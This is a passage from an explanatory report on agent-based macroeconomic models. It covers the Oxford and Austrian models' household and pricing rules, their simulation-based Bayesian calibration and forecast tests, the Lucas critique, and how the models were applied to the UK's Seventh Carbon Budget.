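The government pays every unemployed person the same benefit, regardless of what they used to earn or what their partner earns. If the economy is forecast to shrink by 2%, the benefit rises by about 2%, and it does not fall again in the recovery. The central bank sets its interest rate based on inflation and growth, using a formula estimated from its past decisions.

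Suppose the benefit is £1,200 a quarter. The couple's income falls from £14,000 to £9,200 in the same quarter as the dismissal, because the model has no notice period or redundancy pay. Leaving out sales tax, their planned spending is

$$\hat{C}_h=\max\big\{(1-\sigma)B,\ (1-\sigma)\overline{Y}_h,\ \phi^{\text{CO}}\,\overline{C}_h\big\}$$

where $\sigma$ is their saving rate, $B$ the unemployment benefit, $\overline{Y}_h$ their predicted income, $\overline{C}_h$ their average spending over the past 12 quarters, and $\phi^{\text{CO}}$ the fraction of that average they try to maintain. If the couple save a quarter of their income, they spent £10,500 before the dismissal. With a fraction of 0.8, the three amounts are £900, £6,900 and £8,400, so they cut their spending by 20%. Without the last term they would cut it by 34%. Wiese and colleagues report the 12-quarter window but no value for $\phi^{\text{CO}}$,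 though the fraction strongly affects how far job losses spread to other firms.

### The mortgage and the banks

The couple are unlikely to move to a cheaper home. Homeowners have a one-in-80 chance of considering a move each quarter, whether or not they have lost a job. If the couple did consider one, they would be willing to pay about 28% less than before.

Suppose the couple owe £160,000 on a 25-year mortgage. Each quarter they repay a hundredth of the loan, £1,600, plus 1% interest on the balance, which is another £1,600 in the first quarter. The spending rule leaves out these payments, so the couple do not cut back further to protect their home. In the first quarter they have £800 left after their spending and a £3,200 payment to make, so their savings fall by £2,400. If they began with £6,000 in savings, the money runs out in the third quarter and their account goes into overdraft.

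A consumer loan would not help, because banks limit these loans to 36% of a household's average quarterly income minus its existing debt. Taken literally, this debt includes the mortgage, so almost no one with a mortgage qualifies. Overdrafts have no stated limit, and a household goes bankrupt only when its bank balance and net wealth are both negative. The bank then takes the home if it still has a mortgage. If the couple's house were worth £200,000, they could stay for years. If it were worth £140,000 and they owned little else, they would lose it as soon as their savings ran out. House prices therefore largely determine which unemployed people lose their homes.

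When borrowers go bankrupt, banks write off their remaining debts and shift new lending away from the types of loan with the most failures. Banks also cannot lend more than 12.5 times their own equity. A firm that fails to get a loan still buys all its planned materials and machines, because Wiese and colleagues set the effect of credit shortages on purchases to zero. The firm's account goes into overdraft instead. An AI investment boom in this model would therefore not slow down if banks refused to finance it.

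### Other firms' sales and the missing profits

In the goods market, the couple's £2,100 spending cut lowers demand for other firms' products. Every household divides its spending among industries in the same proportions, so the couple cut restaurant meals and electricity by the same percentage. A real family would probably give up the meals first. Buyers favour cheaper and larger sellers, but since all prices are equal, only size matters. Some firms gain because the accountancy firm now produces more and buys more inputs.

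Suppose households cut back and a restaurant's demand falls from 100 to 98. It had 10 units in stock, the right amount for an output of 100, and now has 12. Next quarter it predicts demand of 98 and subtracts the two surplus units, so it aims to make 96. A 2% fall in sales has led to a 4% cut in production, and some of the restaurant's staff may lose their jobs. The quarter after, its stock is back to 10. If it has kept only enough staff to make 96, the labour line limits its target to 96.9, and it looks for staff again. Cutting production to use up surplus stock makes sense for a furniture maker, but restaurants can't store meals. The model applies the rule to every industry and assumes that stock never spoils.

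When the agents update their accounts, the government has paid one more benefit and collected less income tax, so its deficit grows. It does not cut its purchases in response, because these follow their past trend. Youngman and colleagues call the lack of a bond market a weakness of the model, since rising public debt does not make borrowing more expensive.

The accountancy firm, meanwhile, has saved a wage. If the dismissed employee cost £9,000 a quarter and the corporate tax rate is 25%, the firm keeps £6,750. Wiese and colleagues' rules, unlike those of the Austrian model, have no dividends, so the money stays in the firm's bank account. The firm has no reason to invest it either, since its purchases of machines depend on its production target. Households receive income from their financial assets, but at a fixed rate that does not depend on profits. No firm or bank makes a matching payment,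 which is hard to reconcile with stock-flow consistency. Without dividends, people who lose their jobs spend less but the owners of the firms that gain do not spend more, which biases the Oxford model towards finding that AI depresses total demand.

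## Estimating the remaining parameters and testing the forecasts

The rules of the simulated quarter contain numbers that no statistics office publishes, such as the weight of 0.53 that Austrian firms give to a labour shortage when they plan production. Wiese and colleagues calibrated seven of these free parameters by looking for values that make the simulated economy grow about as fast as the real one. They then compared the model's forecasts with those of simpler models. Both steps used GDP, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment, but not employment, wages or inequality, which are central to most questions about AI.

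### Why nobody can write down the likelihood

Statisticians usually estimate a parameter from its likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed data if the parameter had a given value. If a coin lands heads with probability $p$, the likelihood of seven heads in ten tosses is $120\,p^7(1-p)^3$. This is highest at $p = 0.7$, so 0.7 is the best estimate.

An agent-based model has no such formula. Its randomness comes from the order in which workers, firms, borrowers and buyers meet. Ten job seekers can queue in about 3.6 million different orders, and each order may put different people in work, which changes who spends money and which firms sell their goods. The likelihood of a single GDP figure is the sum of the probabilities of every sequence of meetings that leads to it. With thousands of agents interacting each quarter for several years, there are too many sequences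 to calculate this sum.

Wiese and colleagues use Bayesian inference, which combines the likelihood with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. Bayes's theorem gives the posterior, the updated distribution:

$$\pi(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{m(y)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y$ for the real data, $\pi(\theta)$ for the prior and $p(y\mid\theta)$ for the likelihood. The denominator $m(y)$, the marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. The modellers cannot calculate $p(y\mid\theta)$ or $m(y)$, but they can run the model as often as their computers allow. Two methods use these runs to approximate the posterior.

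### Learning the parameters from simulations

Neural posterior estimation trains a neural network to work backwards from results to parameters.

1. The computer draws a set of parameter values $\theta$ from the prior.
2. It runs the model with these values and reduces the output to a few summary statistics $x$, such as average GDP growth.
3. It repeats this many times, which gives a large collection of pairs $(x, \theta)$.
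4. It trains a network $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$, which takes the statistics and returns a probability distribution over parameters. Training adjusts the network's weights $\phi$ to minimise the average of $-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)$, so the network learns to give high probability to the values that actually produced each result.
5. The modellers feed in the real statistics $y$, and the network returns an approximate posterior.

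Suppose runs with a labour weight near 0.2 mostly give average growth of 0.6% a quarter, and runs with a weight near 0.8 mostly give 0.3%. If observed growth averaged 0.45%, the network would return a distribution centred around 0.5. The distribution would be narrow if runs with the same weight gave nearly the same growth, and wide if their growth varied a lot.

Neural ratio estimation uses a network as a classifier instead. During training, the network receives one simulated result and several sets of parameters, only one of which produced it, and has to pick the right one. To do this well it has to learn, up to a term that does not depend on $\theta$, the ratio

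$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{m(x)}$$

By Bayes's theorem, the posterior is the prior multiplied by $p(y\mid\theta)/m(y)$. The modellers can therefore multiply the prior by the learned ratio and use a standard sampling algorithm to draw parameter values from the result.

Both methods find the best parameter values for the model as written. If a mechanism is missing, the other parameters may shift to compensate, and neither network detects this. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that comparisons of calibration methods have been mostly inconclusive. One comparison found that Bayesian methods did better on four simple models, while another found no clear winner across 41 models. They think the choice of summary statistics matters a great deal, because it determines which parameters modellers can identify from the data. In a labour market model, for example, the unemployment rate and the distribution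 of wages may reveal little about how hard people look for work, so modellers would also need data on how long job searches last and how quickly firms fill vacancies.

### The Oxford set-up and the Austrian estimates

Wiese and colleagues chose seven parameters that seemed to improve the forecasts most. Three are switches that can only be 0 or 1, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, they calibrated the other four parameters using a million simulations and a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The summary statistics were the average growth rates of the five target series from the first quarter of 1990 to the first quarter of 2013. They kept the combination of switches that gave the smallest error for nominal GDP growth over the same period.

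| Parameter | Values allowed | Austrian estimate | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own growth forecast in predicted demand | 0 or 1 | 0 | – |
| Effect of demand pressure on prices | 0 or 1 | 0 | – |
| Effect of cost pressure on prices | 0 or 1 | 0 | – |
| Desired stock as a share of output | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| Weight of labour limits in production targets | 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
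| Weight of material limits | 0 to 1 | 0.03 | about 0 |
| Weight of capital limits | 0 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

These estimates come from neural posterior estimation. Austrian firms in the model almost ignore shortages of materials when they set targets, although a shortage still limits what they can produce. Austria's weight on capital is low compared with the average of 0.56 across the 38 countries.

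The labour weight matters most for hiring, and its estimate is rather uncertain. A variance of 0.02 means a standard deviation of about 0.14, so values from 0.39 to 0.67 are plausible. If a firm lacks the labour to produce 10 units of output and finds all the staff it looks for, after two quarters it would still lack the labour for 1.5 units at the lower value and 4.5 at the higher one. The data do provide some information, since the posterior is clearly narrower than the prior, but the estimate is still close to the prior mean of 0.5.

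Averages over more than 90 quarters also discard a lot of information. An economy that grows steadily can have the same average growth as one that swings between booms and slumps, and the calibration then treats them as equally good.

### What the calibration leaves out

Two consequences for AI follow from the published equations, although Wiese and colleagues do not discuss either.

The targets include neither employment nor inequality, so the calibration could select parameters that give the right GDP growth but the wrong unemployment rate. This can happen because output per worker at normal hours stays constant during a run, so the simulated economy can grow only if more people work or they work longer. If GDP grows by 1.5% a year for three years, simulated firms need about 4.6% more labour, whereas real firms would have met part of that growth through higher productivity. The parameters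 that shape inequality most directly, such as the level of spending that households try to maintain after losing income, are not among the seven being calibrated.

The other consequence concerns prices. With the cost switch at 0, the accountancy firm did not lower its price when its labour costs fell. The calibration is weak evidence that real firms behave this way, because the alternative was extreme. With the cost switch at 1 and the demand switch at 0, the published rule reduces to

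$$P_f(t)=\big(1+\overline{\pi}^{\text{PPI}}(t)\big)\,U_f(t-1)$$

where $U_f(t-1)$ is the firm's cost per unit in the previous quarter and $\overline{\pi}^{\text{PPI}}(t)$ is forecast producer-price inflation. Firms would then sell at cost, adjusted for inflation, and earn almost no profit. The calibration thus compared prices that ignore costs with prices that leave no margin. A weight between 0 and 1 would only delay the outcome, because the price would keep moving towards unit cost. To let AI lower prices by a realistic amount, a modeller would need to rewrite the rule with a profit margin in it.

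The general price level does not respond to AI either, because the shared inflation forecast depends only on past inflation. Import prices follow domestic prices, so cheaper foreign software cannot reduce inflation. With the published settings, the model would show practically the same consumer price inflation with or without AI, however much AI changed costs.

Later publications report no change on either point. Youngman and colleagues still refer readers to the 2024 paper for the full specification. They plan to recalibrate after adding UK household data, but mention no new targets or price settings. The Agile Initiative says more working papers are coming, so the model version used for the UK results may differ from the published one.

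### Forecasts for Austria

Out-of-sample forecasting partly answers an old objection to agent-based models, which is that they have so many parameters that a modeller can match any pattern. The modeller sets up the model with data up to a certain date, forecasts the following years, and compares the forecast with what happened.

Poledna and colleagues did this from 39 starting quarters between early 2010 and late 2019. From each start they forecast up to 12 quarters ahead by averaging 500 runs. They ran three comparisons:

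- against statistical models that predict several variables from their joint past;
- against a DSGE model of Austria and the euro area, for GDP, inflation, household consumption and investment;
- with imposed paths for exports, imports and government consumption.

The last of these is closest to an impact assessment, which also imposes part of the future from outside.

Poledna and colleagues conclude that their model can compete with the benchmarks. In the abstract of their 2020 working paper, they made the stronger claim that it significantly outperformed the benchmarks in the long run, but they left this out of the published abstract. Even matching the benchmarks was notable, since earlier macroeconomic agent-based models had rarely attempted such forecasts. But the benchmarks are not very hard to match. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* cites evidence that DSGE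 models forecast no better than simple statistical benchmarks beyond one quarter.

Firms in the Austrian model plan production with an autoregression, a formula that predicts next quarter's output from this quarter's. Poledna and colleagues explain that these expectations are nearly self-fulfilling. If firms expect 2% growth and have enough workers and materials, they produce 2% more, and the economy grows by about 2%. Much of the forecast over two or three years therefore comes from this formula, so a good forecast is weaker evidence for the rest of the model.

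### Forecasts for 38 countries

Wiese and colleagues tested the Oxford model's forecasts for all 38 OECD countries, starting from 20 different quarters between 2013 and 2017 and looking up to three years ahead. They compared it with the Austrian model, which they set up for each country, and with a simple autoregression. The table gives the reduction in the typical error relative to the autoregression, so a negative number means a larger error.

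| Quantity | Oxford model, 1 quarter | Oxford model, 1 year | Oxford model, 3 years | Austrian model, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 41% | 43% | 62% | −10% |
| Inflation | 44% | 50% | 63% | 2% |
| Household consumption | 60% | 38% | 44% | −22% |
| Government consumption | 73% | 59% | 45% | 0% |
| Investment | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% |

The Oxford figures again use neural posterior estimation; neural ratio estimation gives similar results. Across all starting quarters and quantities, the Oxford model had lower errors than the Austrian model in 33 of the 38 countries. The exceptions include some large economies. The Austrian model's three-year-ahead forecasts of nominal GDP were more accurate for France, Italy and Japan, whichever calibration method the Oxford model used.

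The gains are surprisingly large for a model whose own firms plan with an autoregression, and the scoring method may explain part of them. Poledna and colleagues average their runs before they measure the error. Wiese and colleagues measure the error of each of 1,000 runs and take the median. Random variation between runs then counts as error. If $X_i$ is the result of one run, $\bar{X}$ the average over all runs and $X$ the actual value, the expected squared error of a run is

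$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i-X)^2\big]=(\bar{X}-X)^2+\operatorname{Var}(X_i)$$

If two models had the same average forecast, but one had no randomness and the other had a variance between runs equal to the squared error of that forecast, the first would appear about 29% more accurate. The Austrian model adds random shocks to expectations and trade, while the Oxford model's only randomness is in how agents meet in the markets. The Oxford model's runs therefore probably vary less, which would lower its measured errors even if its average forecast were no better.

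Wiese and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which are less exposed to this problem. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods,

$$B=\frac{m_{\text{Oxford}}(y)}{m_{\text{Austrian}}(y)}$$

so a value above 1 means that the data were more probable under the Oxford model. The calculation averages over the prior and does not use the calibrated values, which penalises the Oxford model for having free parameters. The paper says that about 65% of the Bayes factors favour the Oxford model. Its detailed results show 478 out of 760, or 63%. Of these, 332 exceed 100, which statisticians conventionally call decisive.

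The two measures sometimes rank the models differently. For Norway, the Oxford model has lower GDP errors at every horizon, but all 20 Bayes factors favour the Austrian model. One possible reason is that a model with little randomness can come close to the actual outcome and still assign it almost no probability. Another is the uniform prior, which Wiese and colleagues point out gives weight to parameter values that make the simulated economy collapse.

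They call the overall improvement statistically significant because 28 wins out of 38 countries would already be enough at the 0.5% level. That calculation treats countries as independent, although many share a currency and went through the same recovery. The 760 Bayes factors are even less independent, since forecasts that start one quarter apart cover mostly the same years. The result is still encouraging, but it rests on far fewer than 760 independent tests.

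For the UK, all 20 Bayes factors favour the Oxford model, and its GDP errors are lower at every horizon. But the model's simulated British households presumably came from other countries' surveys, so a model can forecast British GDP well without simulating the country's households realistically.

### Whether detail improves the forecasts

If interactions between many different people drove the forecasts, a model with more agents should forecast better. Di Domenico and colleagues tested this by running the Austrian model with anything from one agent per 100,000 people to one per person. They did the same for Italy, up to one agent per ten people. The number of agents had no effect on accuracy. The forecasts were about as good as those of basic statistical models, and generally better two to three years ahead.

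Di Domenico and colleagues think the number of agents doesn't matter because the agents are too similar and their behaviour is too coordinated. All agents use the same forecasting rule, and firms in an industry share the same parameters. They conclude that the model works mainly as a statistical model of the whole economy, and that data on individual agents and industries add little to it. Modellers still need a large population of agents to show who loses work, but good GDP forecasts are not evidence that this detail is correct.

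They also extended some runs from three years to 50, and the longer runs showed some implausible behaviour. The model also keeps productivity, population and capital constant. This matters little in a three-year forecast, but AI could change productivity a great deal over ten years.

A calibrated model can also fit the past better than it predicts the future. *Economic World Model* calibrated a simulated US economy on 2015 to 2019 and measured how far its path deviated from that of the real economy.

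| Years and runs | Reduction in error from calibration |
|---|---|
| 2015–2019, runs used to choose the parameters | 45.1% |
| 2015–2019, new runs | 33.0% |
| 2020–2025, new runs | 16.8% |

The drop from 45.1% to 33.0% shows that part of the original gain came from fitting the chance events of particular runs. The benefit of calibration then halved in the later years, which included a pandemic and a burst of inflation.

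### Forecasts of the pandemic

Covid-19 let modellers test their forecasts in an abnormal year. Pichler and co-authors forecast the UK recession of spring 2020 before official figures were available, using the government's restrictions on each industry as an imposed path. According to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, who helped to build the model, the forecast was more accurate than those of most public and private institutions. The forecast is probably the best evidence that a data-driven model can predict the effects of an imposed shock.

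But it came from a different model, in which industries are the agents. The modellers also had to forecast only a short period, and they knew which industries the government had closed, whereas no such record exists for the future spread of AI.

A later model of the New York area, which simulates the epidemic and the economy with half a million residents, comes closer to testing effects on different people. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that it reproduced a pattern that more traditional models struggled with, in which high-income people lost fewer jobs but cut their spending more. This is a weaker test than a forecast because the model was fitted to the first lockdown, but unlike a GDP forecast, it checks how job losses and spending vary with income.

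Poledna and colleagues used the Austrian model to estimate that recovery from the first lockdown could take several years. Their results closely matched those of Austria's main forecasting institutions, but this is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than a match with the actual recovery would be. Hommes and Poledna have since built a euro-area model to study whether such models can forecast crises, including the 2008 recession and the sovereign debt crisis.

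### From good forecasts to trustworthy counterfactuals

An assessment of AI compares two simulated economies, at least one of which will never exist. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona argue that such comparisons are more credible if the model has first reproduced what happened under the policies of the time. Their main example is a model of the Washington, D.C. housing market by John Geanakoplos and co-authors, which reproduced the market from 1997 to 2009, including the bubble. The modellers then changed the policies in the model and found that stricter limits on the size of mortgages relative to house values would have restrained the bubble much more than higher interest rates.

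The argument is somewhat persuasive. If a model cannot reproduce a bubble under the policies that were actually in place, there is little reason to trust its simulation of the same bubble under other policies. Comparing the model's output with real data also exposes errors that a modeller could hide in an invented economy.

But models that fit the same history can give different forecasts for a change that the history does not contain. For example, firms might pass on all cost savings to customers in one model and none in another. If costs barely changed during the test years, both models forecast equally well. If AI then halves the cost of providing legal advice, its price falls by half in the first model and stays the same in the second, and the past forecasts give no reason to prefer either. The housing example is less exposed to this problem because borrowers' incomes, interest rates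 and lending standards all varied during the period. AI, however, may change output per worker by more than anything did in the test years of 2013 to 2020.

### The Lucas critique

Even a model that responds correctly to past changes may fail when people adopt new behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection in 1976 to the forecasting models governments then used. In data from the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Once workers expected higher inflation, they demanded higher wages, and the earlier relationship no longer held. Lucas concluded that rules estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy.

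The objection applies to the Oxford model. Its workers base the lowest wage they will accept on their own recent pay, whereas a real translator who believed the profession was finished might accept a lower wage at once. Its firms also base their expectations on the past. Suppose the economy grew by 0.4% a quarter from 2000 to 2025, and AI then raises growth to 1.2% a quarter. After two years, the forecasting formula uses 104 quarters of data from before the change and eight from after it. If it extrapolates average growth, which is roughly what an autoregression of this kind does, firms expect growth of about 0.46% a quarter. Real firms that see a boom coming may build capacity years ahead, and that investment contributes to the boom.

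Modellers' first reply is that agents in these models do learn. In the Austrian model, agents re-estimate their forecasting formula every quarter, and Poledna and colleagues argue that their forecasts tend towards the best that such a simple formula can give. This answers the objection for gradual changes, but agents can take a long time to adjust to a sudden one, as the example above shows.

Modellers also question equilibrium models, which assume that people find the best plan, because people facing a new technology may be unable to do so. Wiese and colleagues cite research in which simple decision rules are often optimal, partly because they are less likely to overfit the past. Lucas's followers wanted equilibrium models built on preferences and technology, which they expected to stay stable when policy changed. That foundation is weaker for studying AI, because AI changes technology.

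Finally, modellers can write the new behaviour into the rules. The New York model uses only one parameter to represent people staying at home because they fear infection. Its results suggest that the economic damage would have been similar if people had stayed home voluntarily instead of under a lockdown. Adding such rules answers the Lucas critique well, because behaviour in the model then changes with circumstances. But the modellers had to know which behaviour to add, and they needed mobile phone data to measure it. For AI, modellers would need rules for retraining, early retirement, adoption by firms and the founding of new companies. The published Oxford model has none of these, and its good forecasts for ordinary years do not show that these behaviours are unimportant.

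### A test on a past technological shift

The most relevant test would use a technology that has already spread, such as computers and the internet in the 1990s. It could run as follows.

1. Build the synthetic population from surveys of about 1995, and calibrate the model with earlier data only.
2. Impose what later happened to investment in computers, to output per worker in each industry and to the technical coefficients for software and equipment.
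3. Run the model with this path and without it.
4. Compare both sets of runs with data that played no part in the set-up, such as employment by industry, wages by level of education, the labour share and relative prices.
5. Repeat the test with the adoption path that forecasters expected in 1995, to see how much error comes from the path and how much from the model.

For each outcome, the improvement from including the technology is

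$$S = 1-\frac{\text{error with the path}}{\text{error without the path}}$$

A value of 0.3 for employment would mean the technology path reduced the model's error by 30%. A value near zero would mean that including data on how the technology spread did not improve the model's forecasts, even if its GDP forecasts were excellent. Running an equilibrium model with the same path would show whether the agent-based rules improve the forecasts.

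The test would not isolate the effect of computers, because trade with China also grew in those years and the dot-com crash led to a recession. Running the test on many countries would help, since they adopted computers at different speeds while facing some of the same world events. A modeller could check whether the simulated labour market changed most in the countries where the real one did. The Oxford model already covers 38 countries, and free software such as *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which implements the Austrian model, would let other teams repeat the exercise. Data would be harder to find, because the European household survey behind the Oxford model began only around 2010.

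The forecasting studies of the Austrian, Italian and Oxford models do not include a test of this kind, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest precedent that Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe is Stéphane Hallegatte's 2008 model of Louisiana, which took the damage from Hurricane Katrina as given and matched the recovery of employment and industries over the following year. A model that similarly matched the economic effects of computers would provide much better evidence for an assessment of AI than more GDP forecasts would.

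The published Oxford model would fail one part of the test because all prices in it rise at the same rate. In the 1990s, computers became much cheaper relative to almost everything else, and this was a large part of why firms and households bought them.

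## Imposing a transition from outside: the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget

The Oxford team had no historical record against which to test its work for the UK government. The researchers had to impose a transition path from the mid-2020s into the 2040s, which they took from the Climate Change Committee (CCC), the independent body that advises the government on emissions.

### What the budget fixes

A carbon budget is a legal limit on the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions over five years, and the government must set each one 12 years before it begins. The UK government's *Carbon Budgets* page gives the seventh as 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, about 87% below the 1990 level. The sixth, for 2033 to 2037, allows 965 million tonnes. Parliament passed the new limit into law on 24 June 2026, according to the Climate Change Laws of the World database (*The Seventh Carbon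 Budget*, 2026).

The law limits emissions but contains no policies for meeting the limit. The government publishes its delivery plan only after the budget has passed, so nobody could simulate the actual policies in time for the decision. As a stand-in, the modellers used the Balanced Pathway from the Climate Change Committee's *The Seventh Carbon Budget*, which describes how the country could stay within the limit. In this pathway, electrification and low-carbon electricity deliver 60% of the emissions cuts by 2040, mostly through electric vehicles, heat pumps and renewables. The extra investment is roughly 1% of GDP.

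### Why earlier budgets had no such analysis

The Agile Initiative explains the gap partly by a lack of tools. For previous budgets the department used UK TIMES, a model that searches for the cheapest way to reach net zero. In outline, it chooses a mix of technologies $x$ to solve

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_t \frac{\text{cost}_t(x)}{(1+r)^t}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{emissions}_t(x)\le \text{limit}_t$$

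where $r$ is the discount rate. The answer is a list of things to build, with a price. It does not show who earns the money that others spend, so it cannot give an effect on unemployment. In their briefing on the budget, Youngman and colleagues add that the cheapest plan may be a poor one for jobs or equality. It might rely on cheap imports, or direct subsidies to richer households because they emit more.

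BEIS, then the UK's business and energy department, estimated in its *Impact Assessment for the sixth carbon budget* (2021) that the chosen level would have a net benefit of £266 billion. It counted benefits to society as a whole, without breaking them down by group, and discussed effects on innovation, competitiveness and exports without quantifying them. It also said it could not account for future macroeconomic developments.

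In *Delivering the UK's carbon targets by 2050 will involve structural shifts*, the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics refers to its own earlier estimate of the sixth budget's macroeconomic effects. So the claim that the first six budgets had no such analysis holds at most for the government's own assessments.

### Three work packages

Youngman and colleagues divided the new work into three packages:

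1. Build a UK baseline from British household surveys and recalibrate the model.
2. Impose the CCC's path as a shock to spending and technical coefficients.
3. Replace parts of that path with the team's own projections of how technologies spread and become cheaper.

The team used a ready-made path before modelling adoption because it wanted first results by mid-February 2026 to influence a decision in June. But the second package therefore has to assume that the CCC is right about both the investment needed and future technical progress.

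### Turning a pathway into model inputs

A climate pathway counts heat pumps and electric cars. The published model contains neither, only agents who buy the products of broad industries, so the modellers have to convert each item into payments and proportions. Youngman and colleagues set out these levers:

| Agents | Money | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Compulsory spending on green capital and goods | Different inputs per unit of output |
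| Households | Compulsory spending on green capital and goods | Different shares of spending for each product |
| Government | Subsidies, financed by borrowing or by cuts elsewhere | – |
| Central bank | An implicit limit on government borrowing | – |

Suppose a heat pump costs £10,000 and the government subsidises £6,000 of it. The household pays the other £4,000 from savings or an overdraft. The government borrows its £6,000 or spends £6,000 less on something else, and the firms that make and install the heat pump receive the full £10,000. The household then spends less on gas and more on electricity.

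That last step would be crude in the published model. All its households divide their spending in the same proportions, so if a third of homes had heat pumps, the modellers would have to move every household's spending a third of the way from gas to electricity. No simulated household would have the bills of a real heat pump owner. The model also has only 18 industries, and the standard classification at that level puts electricity and gas supply in the same industry. Unless the modellers split that industry first, the model would not show a switch between the two.

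For firms, the translation changes the technical coefficients. If $a_s(t)$ is the share of industry $s$ that has switched by year $t$, a simple version is

$$m_{s's}(t)=\big(1-a_s(t)\big)\,m_{s's}^{\text{old}}+a_s(t)\,m_{s's}^{\text{new}}$$

Suppose hauliers with diesel lorries need 20p of fuel and 1p of electricity for every £1 of deliveries, while hauliers with electric lorries need no fuel and 8p of electricity. Once 40% have switched, the industry's coefficients are 12p of fuel and 3.8p of electricity, a saving of 5.2p. The modellers enter the cost of the lorries separately, as compulsory spending, so the simulated hauliers would buy the same lorries on the same dates even if that cost were wrong by half.

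Whether such a programme raises GDP depends largely on how the money would otherwise have been used. If the government borrows the £6,000 for the heat pump, demand for British output rises at first by the amount not spent on imports. If it cuts £6,000 from spending on British services to subsidise an imported heat pump, demand for British output falls. Modellers who impose the same pathway but make different assumptions about funding and imports could therefore disagree on whether it raises or lowers GDP.

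### Public debt without a bond market

The Oxford model makes government borrowing too easy because it has no bond market in which investors could demand a higher interest rate as public debt grows.

If subsidies added 0.5% of GDP a year to borrowing for 15 years, debt would rise by 7.5% of GDP, ignoring interest and growth. If debt started at 100% of GDP, and investors asked for 0.03 percentage points more interest for every extra point of debt, the government's interest rate would rise by 0.225 points. Once the government had refinanced its old bonds at the new rate, this would cost it about 0.24% of GDP a year, nearly half as much as the subsidies. The model leaves out this cost and any resulting rise in mortgage and business rates.

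Youngman and colleagues propose either keeping debt within a realistic range or adding a rule that makes borrowing more expensive as debt rises. Under the first option, the modellers choose the debt ceiling, and therefore how much stimulus a scenario can fund through borrowing.

### The choice of baseline

The team compares the pathway with the CCC's baseline, which assumes no further action to decarbonise. The government's cost-benefit analysis uses a similar baseline without net zero, in which people replace old gas boilers and petrol cars with new ones of the same kind.

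A comparison with either baseline measures the effect of the whole transition, but the decision Parliament faced in June covered only a small part of it. According to Evans, the government expects its existing plan for the sixth budget to cut emissions by 84% by 2040, compared with 87% under the seventh. Most of any simulated effect would therefore come from policies ministers had already announced. To isolate the seventh budget's effect, an analyst would need a baseline that includes those policies.

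### The preliminary results

The Agile Initiative reports that its results suggested the budget could support GDP growth, with broadly neutral effects on inflation and unemployment. It gives no sizes, dates or ranges for these effects, and warns that the findings remain uncertain while the team validates its household data.

The neutral inflation result is the easiest to doubt, because inflation barely responds to costs under the published price settings. Unless the team changed those settings for the UK version, the result follows from them.

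Higher GDP with steady unemployment could have several causes. Employees might work longer hours, or jobs might move to industries with more output per worker. Lower fuel use would also raise GDP without extra work, because GDP is output minus the materials and energy that firms use up. These causes would affect workers quite differently, and the one-sentence summary does not distinguish them.

The Agile Initiative reports no results on inequality, and the team did less work on it than planned. INET Oxford, the institute that ran the project, originally aimed to estimate the impact on people with different incomes and wealth, so that ministers could consider it when dividing the emissions cuts between industries. The team's briefing includes evidence on inequality, but it comes from a model of the French economy coupled to a simulation of 10,000 households. In that study, carbon taxes took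 a larger share of income from poorer households than from richer ones unless the government returned the revenue, for example as an equal payment to each person.

### What the government took from the work

The government published its 137-page impact assessment in June 2026. The assessment cites the team's policy briefing three times, according to the Agile Initiative. The team also believes its presentations and discussions strongly informed the macroeconomic analysis.

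The briefing is probably the one that INET Oxford lists among its publications. It contains no results from the macroeconomic model, but Youngman and colleagues describe the model and promise preliminary findings in 2026. Their main empirical claim is that solar and wind have consistently become cheaper faster than forecasters expected, and that faster deployment would reduce costs further. In a written statement to Parliament as energy secretary, Miliband (2026) similarly argued that earlier action "generates reinforcing effects" that lower costs and strengthen growth. Officials did not quantify these effects. Evans notes that their estimates leave out feedback loops that could bring costs down faster.

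Officials wrote that the investment "has the potential to generate positive impacts on GDP over time", which agrees with the direction of the Oxford result but gives no number. Neither Evans's detailed account of the assessment nor Miliband's statement attributes a figure to the agent-based model. The UK government's press release, *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* (2026), takes its figures on the size of the net-zero economy from CBI Economics, the analysts of a business federation. The 137 pages could still contain a figure from the model, but the government did not use one when it made its case in public.

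The headline numbers came from other work and answer other questions.

| Published result | Produced by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| £865 billion | Government | Benefits minus costs to 2050 in present value, compared with no net zero |
| 1.2% of GDP a year (range 0.8–1.6%) | Government | Net cost of the investment, before climate benefits |
| 0.2% of GDP a year | CCC | The equivalent cost on the CCC's assumptions |
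| £90 billion | Government, also citing the CCC | Loss avoided if a fossil fuel price shock hits in 2040 |
| "Could support GDP growth" | Oxford team | Simulated GDP compared with no further action |

The £865 billion is a net benefit, and the largest benefit it counts is £1,495 billion of avoided climate damage. Without that, the costs would exceed the other benefits by £630 billion. No simulated household receives the avoided damage as income, so the £865 billion is not an increase in GDP. Similarly, a net cost of 1.2% of GDP does not make GDP 1.2% smaller, because the money a household spends on a heat pump is income for the people who make and install it, some of whom are in Britain.

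### Central-bank scenarios for Italy

Catalano, Di Domenico and Riccetti (2026), in *Testing climate NGFS scenarios through the lens of a large-scale ABM*, give fuller results for a similar exercise. They start from the Austrian model as Di Domenico and colleagues had fitted it to Italy. The scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), whose scenarios central banks use to test how climate change and climate policy could affect the financial system. Catalano and colleagues use three:

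- Net Zero, with early and coordinated action;
- Delayed Transition, with late and abrupt action;
- Current Policies, with no new action.

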